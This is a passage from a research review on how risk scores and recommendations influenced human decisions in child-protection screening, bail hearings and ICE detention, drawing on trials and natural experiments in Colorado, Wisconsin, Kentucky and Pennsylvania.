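The trial also provides tentative evidence about race. Without the tool, teams investigated low-scoring Black children much more often than other low-scoring children, and with it the rates were similar. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in the comparison had as few as 23. The change was not statistically significant in the preregistered version of the analysis. An earlier draft reported strong evidence that the tool reduced differences in harm between advantaged and disadvantaged groups. Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to a software error, and the reductions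 they now report could be due to chance.

### What the discussion notes reveal

At each meeting, one worker took notes while the others talked. Grimon and Mills used these notes to study how a score could improve the choice of families to investigate even though it hardly affected which scores got investigated. They had a computer model sort the notes from about 11,000 reports into 131 topics, and tested whether they could tell from the topics alone which teams had access to the tool. Given one set of notes from each group, the model would pick out the set from a team with the tool about 55% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

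The researchers then counted words they expected the tool to make more common. Words about family structure, such as "sibling" and "custody", appeared in the notes for about 59% of children without the tool and 63% with it. For words about time, such as "prior", "new" and "immediate", the shares were 65% and 69%. The increase in time words was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, while the increase in family words fell just short of it.

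Grimon and Mills infer that the tool led workers to focus on information that complements the score. By summarising the family's history, it may have freed workers from piecing that history together and let them ask what was new about the present allegation. The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases. Harm fell by about 0.1 standard deviations among children whose notes contained signs of uncertainty, such as "unclear" or a question mark, and did not change among the others. The pattern was similar for discussions that lasted at least 15 minutes.

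The word counts also fit simpler explanations. The screen listed a separate score for every child in the family, so a note-taker might write "siblings" just to record those scores. "Prior" and "history" are natural words for describing the score, which mostly summarises the past. The researchers counted these words together with "new" and "current", so the total cannot show whether workers paid more attention to the present allegation or to the history that the software had already summarised.

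Notes are also an incomplete record of what a team considered, and Grimon and Mills describe this evidence as suggestive. They cannot rule out that seeing any score, whatever its value, reminded workers to think about the family's history. If so, a written reminder to check the history might have achieved part of the same effect. The trial could have tested this with a third group of families for whom the screen showed the reminder but no score.

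### Workers with the score, or the score alone

Grimon and Mills could not legally let the software decide, so they estimated what would have happened if it had. They ranked the control-group children by score and assumed that the agency investigated the top 30%. The outcome then depends on whether the workers had made the same choice.

| | Score alone would investigate | Score alone would not investigate |
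|---|---|---|
| Workers investigated | Outcome known | Assume the child would have been no worse off |
| Workers did not investigate | Subtract an assumed benefit from the known harm | Outcome known |

The assumption in the top right cell favours the software, because it treats every investigation the software would have cancelled as useless. For the bottom left cell, the researchers tried a range of benefits from investigation, assuming the same benefit for every child. If a child's harm index was 0.6 and an investigation would have lowered it by 0.5, they gave the child a value of 0.1. They did not let any value fall below that of a child with no relevant hospital visits.

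Workers with the tool did slightly better than the score alone for realistic benefits of up to one standard deviation, and about equally well for larger ones. Because the difference could be due to chance, the paper's claim that people and software together would outperform automation is too strong as a statement about children's health. Still, the workers at least matched an estimate that was very generous to the software.

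The comparison also involves a particular kind of tool, which could not read the new allegation and predicted foster care rather than the benefit of an investigation. A system with more information or a better target might perform better. It would also need to follow the laws that require or forbid certain investigations, whatever the risk.

The researchers also considered a rule that would force an investigation for the highest scores, as an agency in Pittsburgh has done. Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate, the harm index was later almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool, but only about 0.1 above with it. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that once workers can see the score, a mandatory rule may reach few additional children who need help. The rule would also take away the workers' choice.

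Acting on the score alone would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income families than the workers investigated, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm for them. The estimate of who would be investigated requires fewer assumptions than the one about health, because it only involves counting the families each rule would select.

### Douglas County and the problem of repeat reports

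Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2022) ran a trial of a similar score in Douglas County, also in Colorado. According to Grimon and Mills, access to the score slightly reduced the time teams spent on discussion and changed investigation rates somewhat. But the trial could not show whether children were better or worse off.

Disruption from COVID-19 and the method of randomisation both contributed to the problem. The Douglas County trial randomised which team had the tool on which day, so a family could have no score after one report and receive one after the next. If teams had the tool half of the time, a family with three reports would have a one in eight chance of never receiving a score. Many families in the control group would therefore receive scores too, which would shrink any difference in later harm between the groups. This matters a great deal because most reports involve families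 who have been reported before.

Even the larger trial by Grimon and Mills had a statistical power of only about 20% for a 15% change in foster care placements, meaning it had about a one in five chance of detecting such a change if it was real. The lack of clear results about children in Douglas County is therefore not evidence that the tool failed to help them. Randomising by day does have the advantage that a team using the tool for every family on a given day works more like an agency that has fully adopted it.

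### One judge in Dane County

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where software advised judges on bail decisions, which judges usually make alone. The tool scores the risk that an arrested person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A further set of rules combines the scores with local policy and recommends either cash bail, which requires a deposit, or a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return.

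Court staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only if the case number was even. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from lawyers about the person's job, family or criminal record. The judge was free to reject the recommendation.

In early results covering 1,891 people, Imai and colleagues found that the printout had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The judge required cash bail from about 25% of people without the printout and 26% with it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same trial and breaks down how often the judge's decisions matched the recommendation.

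| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the software recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the software recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |

The software calculated a recommendation for every case, so the researchers could measure how often the judge agreed with it, even when the judge had not seen it. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The judge required bail more often when the software recommended it and less often when it did not. These changes almost cancelled out, so the overall bail rate alone would not have revealed them.

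The judge still rejected about a quarter of the recommendations, including nearly half of those for cash bail. The judge would have agreed with the software about 70% of the time without the printout, so most of the 75.5% match cannot be attributed to the advice. The 5.6-point increase may understate the printout's influence if it led the judge towards the recommendation in some cases and away from it in others. The increase also cannot show whether the judge weighed the advice or merely deferred to it.

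### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

To find out whether the judge's decisions improved, Ben-Michael and colleagues had to deal with missing outcomes. As in Albright's model of bail, a failed release is visible but a needlessly strict decision is not. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes they can observe.

Random assignment gets around this problem. The two groups should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond, even if nobody knows that share. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of these people in one group, fewer people in that group must have received cash bail needlessly. The counts that Imai and colleagues published for new crimes illustrate this.

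| In every 100 people | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4 | 53.1 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 22.4 | 21.3 |
| Cash bail, behaviour on a signature bond unknown | 25.2 | 25.6 |

Suppose 70 in 100 people would commit no new crime on a signature bond. The judge then needlessly required cash bail from 17.6 of them without the printout (70 minus 52.4) and from 16.9 with it (70 minus 53.1). If the true number were 75, both figures would rise by 5, but the difference would still be 0.7. The visible mistakes also fell, by 1.1. On these simple counts, the printout reduced total mistakes by just under 2 per 100 decisions.

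The same calculation gives slightly more mistakes with the printout for missed court dates and violent crimes. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more precise method that accounts for differences between individual cases, and found no statistically significant change in the overall rate of mistakes for any of the three outcomes. They also found no clear sign that the printout made the judge better at choosing when to override the recommendation.

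The method requires that the printout affect people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. If the judge told a defendant that the computer had rated him dangerous, and this frightened him into behaving well, the calculation would be wrong. The printout in one case must also not affect the judge's decisions in later cases. The researchers used only each person's first case in the trial to make this second assumption more plausible, but a judge who sees hundreds of printouts may start to apply their way of assessing risk to cases without one.

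Deciding what counts as a mistake also involves a value judgement. The method treats cash bail as correct for anyone who would miss court or commit a crime on a signature bond, even if bail would not have prevented it. Imai and colleagues tried to separate people whose misconduct a stricter decision would prevent from those who would misbehave either way, but this requires stronger assumptions. The comparison also depends on how much weight an agency gives to each kind of mistake.

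Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range of possible results for the software on its own. They knew what happened when the judge gave a signature bond to someone for whom the software recommended bail. But in the roughly 8% of cases where the software recommended a signature bond and the judge required bail, they had to consider every possible outcome. They still concluded that the software would have imposed needless cash bail substantially more often than the judge. It recommended bail for about 36% of people, compared with the judge's 25%. A large language model tested in place of the judge also did worse.

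These are interim results, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them mainly as an illustration of their method. They also come from a single judge, so they cannot show how judges differ in their overrides.

### Why the results might differ

Access to a score seems to have improved decisions in the Colorado trial, while scores and a recommendation made no clear difference in the Dane County trial. The trials differ in too many ways to tell why their results differed, so the explanations here are conjectures.

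| | Colorado trial | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | A team of about five, unanimously | One judge |
| What the software provided | A score | Scores and a recommendation |
| What it summarised | Mainly the household's history with child protection | Nine factors, mostly about criminal history |
| Effect on agreement with the software | No increase in investigations at high scores | Up by 5.6 percentage points |
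| Measure of success | Later harm to children | Match between the decision and a person's likely behaviour |

Grimon and Mills think it helped that workers knew exactly what the score left out. It ignored the new allegation, so they had a clear reason to keep using their own judgement. But the judge also had information that the software lacked, such as the police officer's account, so exclusive information cannot be the whole explanation. It may also have mattered that the score came without a recommendation. A team has to work out what a score means for a particular family, whereas a judge can just accept or reject "cash bail". McLaughlin and Spiess's model also predicts that a recommendation can distort decisions if the judge fears overriding it and being wrong, although nobody measured that fear in Dane County.

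Deciding in a team may have encouraged workers to explain how they interpreted the score. The estimated benefits were somewhat larger in bigger teams, but the difference could be due to chance, and the researchers did not assign team sizes at random. The amount of work a summary saves may also matter. A family's history can be scattered across years of records, and a team has only minutes to find it, whereas a judge can read a short list of past convictions without help.

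Some of the contrast may come from how the researchers measured success. Grimon and Mills would have found no improvement if they had counted a decision as correct only when it matched a child's predicted risk. If the Dane County researchers could have measured the harm each decision caused or prevented, including the effects of jail on people who could not pay bail, they might have found benefits or drawbacks that their method leaves out.

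The true effects may also be more alike than they look. The Colorado result is only just statistically significant, and the Dane County trial could have missed a small improvement. A trial that gave some teams the score alone and others the same score with a recommendation would test one of these explanations directly. It would need many more families than either study had, because the difference between two versions of a tool is likely to be smaller than the difference between a tool and none.

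## Natural experiments when the advice changed

Governments sometimes change the advice their software gives without replacing the software or the staff. These natural experiments let researchers compare decisions across a whole state or country, whereas the trial in Dane County covered a single judge. But the new advice isn't assigned to cases at random, so researchers have to rule out other reasons why decisions changed.

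### A recommendation added to an old score

Soon after an arrest, a Kentucky judge decides whether the defendant must pay money to leave jail. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) describes a man who faced drug, traffic and gun charges in 2018. He could not pay his $7,500 bail and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

From March 2011 to June 2013, Kentucky used one fixed checklist to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. A pretrial officer, who worked for the court, answered 12 yes-or-no questions and added up the points. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and an earlier felony conviction added 1. A score of 0–5 meant low risk, 6–13 moderate and 14–24 high. The officer then phoned a judge, who decided within a few minutes without seeing the defendant. The officer could tell the judge the risk level but did not give the score.

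On 8 June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk and did not change the checklist. Albright notes that judges could easily override the recommendation. They had to give the officer a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

The law recommended release without money bail for scores below 14, the low and moderate risk range, which covered about 90% of cases. Judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without money bail, and a cutoff of 4 would have matched that practice. The predictions didn't dictate either cutoff, and the legislature chose the higher one because it wanted fewer people in jail.

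### Comparing changes on either side of a line

Judges might have become more lenient in the summer of 2011 anyway, perhaps because the jails were full. A simple before-and-after comparison would count that change as an effect of the law. Albright therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that a policy affects with the change in a group that it does not. If lenient decisions rose by 20 percentage points for people at low or moderate risk and by 4 points for people at high risk, the policy's estimated effect would be the 16-point difference, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

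In more than 130,000 cases, lenient decisions rose by 15 or 16 percentage points more for people at low or moderate risk than for people at high risk, an increase of about half from the starting rate of 31%. The two groups had followed similar trends before the law, but Albright could check less than three months of earlier decisions because Kentucky had revised the checklist in March.

The law also changed more than bail. For many minor offences it required police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, which would have changed the mix of people in jail. Albright left those offences out of the analysis.

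People at low and high risk differ in many ways, so some other event could still have affected one group more than the other. Albright's second method avoids most of this problem by focusing on people close to the line between moderate and high risk. A defendant with 13 points is much like one with 14, but after June 2011 only the defendant with 13 was recommended for lenient bail. Albright estimates that after that date, scoring 13 instead of 14 raised the chance of lenient bail by 12.7 percentage points.

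Part of that gap had other causes. The judge heard "moderate" for one defendant and "high" for the other, and people just above the line were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting 6.5 from 12.7 leaves 6.2 percentage points attributed to the recommendation. Economists call this method difference-in-discontinuities, because it compares the jump at a cut-off before and after a change. Judges gave lenient bail to only 16% of defendants who scored 14, so an extra 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 40%.

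### Judges who had ignored the score

Before June 2011, a pretrial officer and a judge could discuss a case without mentioning the risk level. The new law required them to consider it. Some judges may therefore have started using the prediction at the same time as they started using the recommendation. If so, the 6.2 points would include some of the prediction's effect.

Albright estimated how often judges had used the risk level by looking at the cutoff between low and moderate risk. Judges hear a different risk level on each side of the cutoff, but the law recommends lenient bail on both.

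| Gap in lenient bail between the two sides of the line | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high risk (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low and moderate risk (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

If judges had always used the risk level, the gap between low and moderate risk should have been the same before and after the law. The earlier gap was 80% as large as the later one, so Albright infers that judges had used the level in about 80% of cases. In the other 20%, the law introduced the level and the recommendation together.

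The next step is to subtract the effect of the level in those cases. Hearing "high" instead of "moderate" can explain at most the 6.5-point gap that existed before the law. Judges then used the level in only 80% of cases, so its full effect is at most 6.5 ÷ 0.8, or 8.1 points. A fifth of that is 1.6 points, so the recommendation by itself accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 points. Dividing that range by the starting rate of 16% gives Albright's estimate that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% near the line.

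The correction depends heavily on the 80% figure, which is uncertain because the 2.0-point change behind it could be due to chance. If judges had used the level in only half of cases, the same calculation would put the lower limit at about zero. The correction also assumes that judges who ignored the level would have reacted to it as the others did.

Another of Albright's tests is perhaps more convincing, and it does not rely on the 80% figure. It covers defendants who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no points. Any judge could tell that they were low risk, so the label "low" should have made almost no difference. Yet the rate of lenient decisions for these defendants rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

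### Why the judges changed their decisions

Albright's explanation matches the formal model, in which a recommendation moves a judge's threshold by making a mistake less harmful to her. "Some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature," Albright told McKay. The results show that the recommendation influenced judges beyond the prediction it conveyed, but not that blame was the reason. Judges would have made the same decisions if they had accepted the legislature's view of how much risk the public should bear, or if they had preferred not to explain themselves to the pretrial officer.

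These explanations imply different effects on discretion. Shared blame makes it safer for a judge to use a power she already had. Having to give reasons makes it slightly harder to depart from the advice, though in Kentucky the extra work took seconds.

The size of the effect may not carry over to other tools. The recommendation came from elected lawmakers, and a judge may care less about advice from a software company. Kentucky's judges also decided by phone, so they knew little about each defendant. McLaughlin and Spiess expect people to rely more on a recommendation when they have less information about a case. Nothing limited how many people the judges could release, whereas the Colorado child-protection teams could not have investigated many more families, whatever their software showed.

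Judges also continued to reject much of the advice, requiring money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it, by Albright's figures. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concludes that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. The Intercept (2020), however, reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory.

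These findings are compatible because Albright measured whether a judge's first decision required money for release, and a defendant who would have paid leaves jail either way. Lenient decisions can therefore become much more common while the number of people in jail falls only a little.

### When ICE removed an option

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) decides whether to detain noncitizens it has arrested or release them while their cases continue. Its software, the Risk Classification Assessment, rates each person's danger to the public and risk of absconding and recommends what to do. Officers and their supervisors can accept or override the recommendation.

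The software could once recommend detention without bond, release on bond or outright release, or refer the case to a supervisor without a recommendation. A data analysis in a court declaration published by the civil liberties group NYCLU (2020) indicates that ICE removed the bond option in about February 2015 and the release option in about June 2017, which left detention as the only recommendation. According to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*, the Department of Homeland Security said it had removed "release" to bring the tool into line with President Trump's executive order on border security, which called for an end to "catch and release".

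In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) compares decisions made shortly before and after the software changed on 5 June 2017. The share of people released, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. Trump had signed the order months earlier, so the software change explains a sudden drop in June better than a general shift in policy does, unless managers also gave their staff new instructions at the same time.

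Officers could still release anyone they could release before. If they had kept judging each person the same way, they would have overridden the software much more often. Suppose the old version recommended detention for 60 of every 100 people, and officers released one of those 60 and nine of the other 40. If the new version recommended detention for all 100 and the officers' judgement stayed the same, they would still release ten people, and the share of detention recommendations they overrode would rise from under 2% to 10%. Hausman found that the actual share rose only slightly.

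Supervisors also became more likely to overrule the few officers who ordered a release against the advice. The officers' formal authority had not changed, but their discretion had narrowed in the sense used here, because ICE had removed release from the options the software could suggest and ordering it anyway was now less likely to succeed.

Hausman calls the change a policy decision that ICE carried out through software. If ICE had instead sent its officers a memo telling them to release fewer people, lawyers and journalists might have read it. A change to the software's list of possible recommendations is much harder for outsiders to notice.

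### Why the ICE study cannot isolate the recommendation

Kentucky kept its risk levels and added a recommendation, but ICE changed several things at once. It altered how the software scored a person's risk of absconding and reduced referrals to supervisors by two-thirds. After these changes, the software recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

The new version might rate a man as a high flight risk and recommend detention when the old version would have rated him medium and recommended release. An officer who detains him may do so because she now believes he will disappear, or because she is reluctant to contradict the software. If the old version would instead have referred his case to a supervisor, a third possible explanation is that she now makes a decision the supervisor used to make. Hausman says he cannot measure how much the new scores and the new recommendations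 each contributed, and Albright makes the same point about the study.

To separate the effect of the score from that of the recommendation, researchers would need people whose scores stayed the same while the recommendation changed. Without such cases, the ICE evidence can't show an agency what would happen if it kept a score and dropped the advice. For many other practical purposes the distinction doesn't matter, since a court or a legislature may only want to know how the new software affected releases.

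### Officers who reshaped the tool

ICE officers also influenced the software. *The Human Factor* compares how often officers and supervisors rejected the tool's assessments of low-risk people with how often they rejected its assessments of high-risk people. Larger gaps between these rates led to more punitive scoring in later versions. The article concludes that ICE updated the tool to suit staff who already favoured detention.

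A related article, *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, accuses officers in the New York City area of manipulating the tool. The manipulation it describes is the blanket detention of low-risk immigrants, which the tool was supposed to discourage, rather than the entry of false answers. *Punishing with Impunity* similarly argues that officers' punitive use of detention defeated attempts at reform from above, and that ICE ended up detaining nearly every migrant without bond.

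This account of officers defying the software seems to conflict with Hausman's account of officers following it, but his figures suggest how both can be right. Before June 2017, officers rejected well over half of the software's recommendations to release someone, but almost none of its recommendations to detain. The software had far more influence when it recommended what officers were already inclined to do. Its release recommendations still had some influence, because releases fell by half once it stopped making them.

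Hausman knows of no other setting in which officials almost never overrode advice to detain. In one study he cites, criminal court judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain and only 12% of the recommendations to release. He suggests that ICE officers may behave differently because they answer to supervisors, while judges decide independently. A tool that is officially only advisory may therefore be close to binding in an agency with a strict hierarchy.

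Staff influence on the software also makes it harder for researchers to measure the effect of the advice. If an agency rewrites its tool to match what officials prefer, decisions after the update will resemble the new advice even if nobody reads it. Hausman reduced this problem by comparing decisions made in the few weeks before and after a single date, because officers' preferences are unlikely to change overnight.

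### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

ICE changed its advice on purpose, but in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the advice changed because of a technical fault. The county gives its child-abuse hotline staff a risk score to help them decide which reports to investigate, and for some families the software showed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to test whether staff followed the tool even when it was wrong.

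After the county introduced the tool, staff decisions moved towards its scores overall, but staff followed a score less often when it was wrong than when it was right. In a later version of the paper, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) call departures from wrong scores "corrective overrides".

A screener who never looked at the score would produce the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't show that the staff could spot the errors. Suppose the software shows 18 for a family that should have received 9. The screener has heard the caller's account and looked up the family's records, and the family seems fairly safe to her, so she closes the report. Her decision agrees with the correct score and disagrees with the wrong one. Across many families, her decisions will match correct scores more often than wrong ones because she and a working tool respond to the same facts.

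The shift towards the tool after its introduction makes this explanation less likely for the staff as a whole. They were using the scores, but their own reading of the case still influenced them enough to move some decisions away from a wrong score. This is good evidence that they were not simply deferring, though it does not show that any of them realised the software was broken.

It also doesn't show that the wrong scores were harmless, since people can partly resist bad advice and still make worse decisions because of it. Screeners might reject a wrong score of 18 more often than a correct 18, and still investigate the family more often than if they had seen the correct score of 9. Albright cites a study of sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) that used officials' mistakes in calculating recommended sentences. Recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low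 affected the sentences that judges imposed.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

An override rate shows how much people use their discretion, but not how well they use it. A judge who rejects 30% of recommendations may be right in most of those cases or in very few. In Allegheny County, the researchers could recognise some bad advice because they knew which scores were wrong. Bail recommendations usually can't be checked this way, because researchers would have to know what each defendant would have done if released.

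That information is missing for everyone the judge kept in jail, which is the selective-labels problem from the Dane County trial.

Researchers cannot fill the gap by assuming that detained people would have behaved like those whom judges released. Judges try to release the safer defendants, often using things they noticed in court that are not in the data. Leaving out detained people is no better, because that removes every decision to detain from the test.

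*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) had no randomised trial, so it uses differences between judges to account for the missing outcomes of detained defendants. Where a court assigns cases more or less at random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, but some judges release many more of them than others. The more lenient the judge, the more

 people are released whom strict judges would have detained, and their outcomes can then be observed. Researchers can extrapolate from that trend to estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone.

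The following numbers are invented to show how this works.

| Share of defendants released | Misconduct among those released | Misconduct per 100 defendants |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (strict judge) | 20% | 14 |
| 80% (average judge) | 22% | 17.6 |
| 90% (lenient judge) | 24% | 21.6 |
| 100% (no such judge) | 26%, by following the trend | 26 |

The average judge detains 20 of every 100 defendants, and 17.6 of the 80 she releases commit misconduct. If 26 of the 100 would commit misconduct when released, then 8.4 of the 20 she detained would have done so and the other 11.6 would not. Nobody can tell which of the 20 belong to which group, but the totals are enough to judge her decisions as a whole.

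For a fair comparison, the algorithm must release as many people as the judge, since a lenient judge would otherwise look worse just for releasing more people. Suppose the algorithm would release the 80 people with the lowest scores, while the average judge detained ten of them and released ten people with higher scores instead. Suppose also that the researchers follow the same kind of trend for the 80 low-scoring people alone and find that 15 would commit misconduct if all were released. The judge's choices would lead to 17.6 cases of misconduct, compared with 15 for the algorithm's, so her overrides increased misconduct without increasing the number of people released.

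She still did a little better than chance. If she had picked her ten swaps at random, there would have been about 18.6 cases, because she would have exchanged people with an average risk of 19% for people with an average risk of 55%. Random overrides of a useful tool do harm, so an official needs information the tool lacks just to break even.

The method is more reliable when the most lenient judge in a court releases nearly all defendants, say 90%, because the trend then has to be extended only a little to reach 100%. If she releases only 70%, the result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. The method also requires judges to receive comparable cases. A judge who works only at weekends, for example, may see more drunk drivers than her colleagues.

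### Most judges did worse, and a few did better

Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

The 90% is a share of judges, so it does not show that nine out of ten overrides were mistakes. A judge who does worse overall may still be right in many individual cases. The result does suggest that most judges in that court system would have decided more accurately with less discretion, or if they had used it less. This agrees with an earlier estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), cited by Albright, that an algorithm deciding alone could cut jail populations by 42% with no increase in crime.

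"Better" here means more accurate about misconduct. This standard is reasonable for these judges because the law required them to release most defendants and to consider only facts relevant to the risk of misconduct. A judge who released a father because he had nobody to look after his children would count as mistaken if the father then missed a court date. In child protection, officials also have to consider whether a family would benefit from help, so a test based on a single outcome could make a good override look like a mistake.

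The information available to officials probably matters too. The Colorado workers, who did at least as well as the score alone, had a detailed new allegation that the software could not read. A bail judge may have little to add to a list of past convictions except an impression of the defendant, which can be misleading.

Fear can also mislead judges. Albright reports that Angelova and colleagues found that judges made harsher decisions after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. A judge who reacts to that arrest is using her discretion, but the arrest contains no information about the person in front of her.

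A ban on overrides would therefore improve the average decision in such a court, but it would also block the useful overrides made by its best judges. Allowing overrides only by judges with a good record would avoid that loss in principle, but the court would need many cases to tell a skilled judge from a lucky one. Defendants could also reasonably object if their chance of a second opinion depended on which judge they were assigned.

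### Judges before an election

Elections make a judge's mistakes politically riskier without changing the software, whereas Kentucky changed the advice but not the judges' jobs. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examines bail decisions by judges who face competitive partisan elections, and whether public scrutiny leads them to use algorithms more effectively.

Just before an election, judges who were running again became much more likely to follow the software's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. They had no reason to trust the software more before the election than after it, so the timing suggests that they feared blame. This is some of the clearest evidence outside formal models that the personal consequences of an error affect how officials respond to advice.

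Misconduct hardly changed. Since people in jail cannot miss court or commit new crimes outside, detaining more high-risk defendants should have reduced it at least a little. Perhaps most of the additional detainees would have behaved well if released, or perhaps there were too few of them to affect the overall rate. Agreement with the software rose sharply without a clear gain in public safety, and the people whom judges detained in those weeks were in jail partly because of when they were arrested.

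## Observation of officials using decision aids

Court records can show that judges followed the software more closely before an election, but not why they did so or whether a judge read the recommendation at all. To find out, researchers have to watch officials at work, record their meetings or interview them. These methods measure a tool's effect less reliably than an experiment does, but they can uncover choices that never reach an agency's records, including some that officials make before the software produces anything.

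### Recorded meetings in Douglas County

During the Douglas County trial, the child-protection agency filmed 52 of the meetings in which teams of caseworkers decided which reports to investigate. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 41 recordings that saved properly, which covered 207 reports. Research assistants transcribed the recordings and timed each stage of the discussion. The researchers then grouped the workers' remarks into themes they developed as they read. They did this twice, independently, and settled the differences.

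Teams spent about 12 minutes on an average report. They looked up the family's history, read the new allegation and discussed whether to investigate. Teams with access to the tool opened the score only after this discussion. The score predicted removal from home on the same scale of 1 to 20 as in the larger Colorado trial. The recordings therefore contain the teams' first judgements, which agencies seldom write down.

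Workers welcomed a score that agreed with their decision. When a team had decided to close a report and then saw a low score, someone would remark that it made sense, and the team moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of a worker questioning such a score.

Middling scores frustrated the teams. One team was unsure about a complicated report, opened the score, saw an 8 and was still unsure. A worker in another meeting called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". The teams had to either investigate or close each report and could not postpone the decision, so a number near the middle of the scale seemed useless.

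The 20-point scale made a low-risk score of 8 look neutral. The screen also showed the chance of removal at each score, which was below 5% for every score under 9 and 35% for a score of 20. A team could have decided what level of risk justified an investigation and compared each family's risk with it, but the workers discussed only the score out of 20. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest hiding mid-range scores because they help least, and these teams more or less ignored those scores anyway.

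### When the score disagreed with the team

The workers discussed a score most when it surprised them. They often expected a particular number, and sometimes made a game of guessing it before they opened the tool. When the score differed from their own view of the family, they usually attributed the difference to a fault in the tool.

They gave three kinds of reason. They said the tool relied too heavily on the past, so it exaggerated the danger in families with long records and missed recent events such as a divorce. They also thought it gave too much weight to particular facts, especially parents' drinking. Finally, they said it lacked context, such as whether the person who made the report was trustworthy or whether a social worker was already helping the family. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the earlier concerns.

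Eiermann and colleagues describe this as rationalising, but some of the workers' reasons were sound. The score did not use the new allegation, so a worker who said that it could not reflect a child's injury was right. Other reasons were mistaken. Several workers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the tool did not use those records. All of them had attended a three-hour training session, but some admitted they had not read the materials.

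The workers examined only the scores they disliked, which is better evidence that they were rationalising. A tool that relies too heavily on the past has that flaw even when it agrees with the team. Selten and colleagues similarly found that police officers trusted advice more when it matched their professional opinion.

The timing of the score may also have mattered. Because the team saw it last, it could not influence their first judgement, but by then the workers had a conclusion to defend, a problem Sivaraman and colleagues raised about showing advice to experts late. In the larger Colorado trial, workers could open the score early enough for it to influence the discussion. This might help explain why Grimon and Mills found signs of a benefit there, though nobody has tested the two orders against each other.

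### Two decisions that changed

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In the first, the team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important information. After seeing a score of 16, one worker returned to the child's cuts, whose cause was still uncertain, and persuaded the others to reconsider. In the second, the team had meant to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had another report open. A score of 20 made one worker uncomfortable with closing it, and the team messaged the colleagues handling the open report to propose a single investigation.

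The team does not seem to have simply deferred to the score in either case. The score of 16 led it to re-examine evidence it already had, and the score of 20 led it to an option it had not been considering. If the score widened discretion in Douglas County, it did so in cases like these.

Among teams that had a score to look at, this happened more often than two times in 207, but the paper does not report how many reports those teams reviewed. The researchers also tested whether teams investigated high-scoring families more often and found no significant link, but the estimate is imprecise. It is compatible with the odds of an investigation being anywhere from about 60% lower to about 80% higher at a score of 15 than at a score of 5. The absence of a link would also not prove that the score had no influence, since the larger Colorado trial found no link either.

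The transcripts also contain one sign of narrower discretion. A team that wanted to close a report worried that a supervisor would overturn the decision "because of the score". The score was officially not a recommendation, and the agency had told its staff that it did not require any particular action. These workers still expected to have to defend a departure from it, a worry that an agency's log would not record.

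### Judges who never looked

In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow asked public officials in interviews whether they ignored decision aids, deferred to them or combined them with their own judgement. Most said they combined the two, which Snow calls "artificing". Some ignored the tool, and few deferred to it. Their approach seemed to depend on whether they understood the tool, saw value in it, could modify it and found that it matched their expectations, and on how they regarded human judgement.

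Criminal court judges in Pennsylvania hardly used their tool. Since July 2020, software has sorted people awaiting sentence into low, typical and high risk of reconviction. For those at low or high risk, the judge's form shows the words "Additional Information", a recommendation to order a background report before sentencing. The aim was to help judges find candidates for alternatives to ordinary sentences, but the state's sentencing commission found that judges ordered these reports no more often than before.

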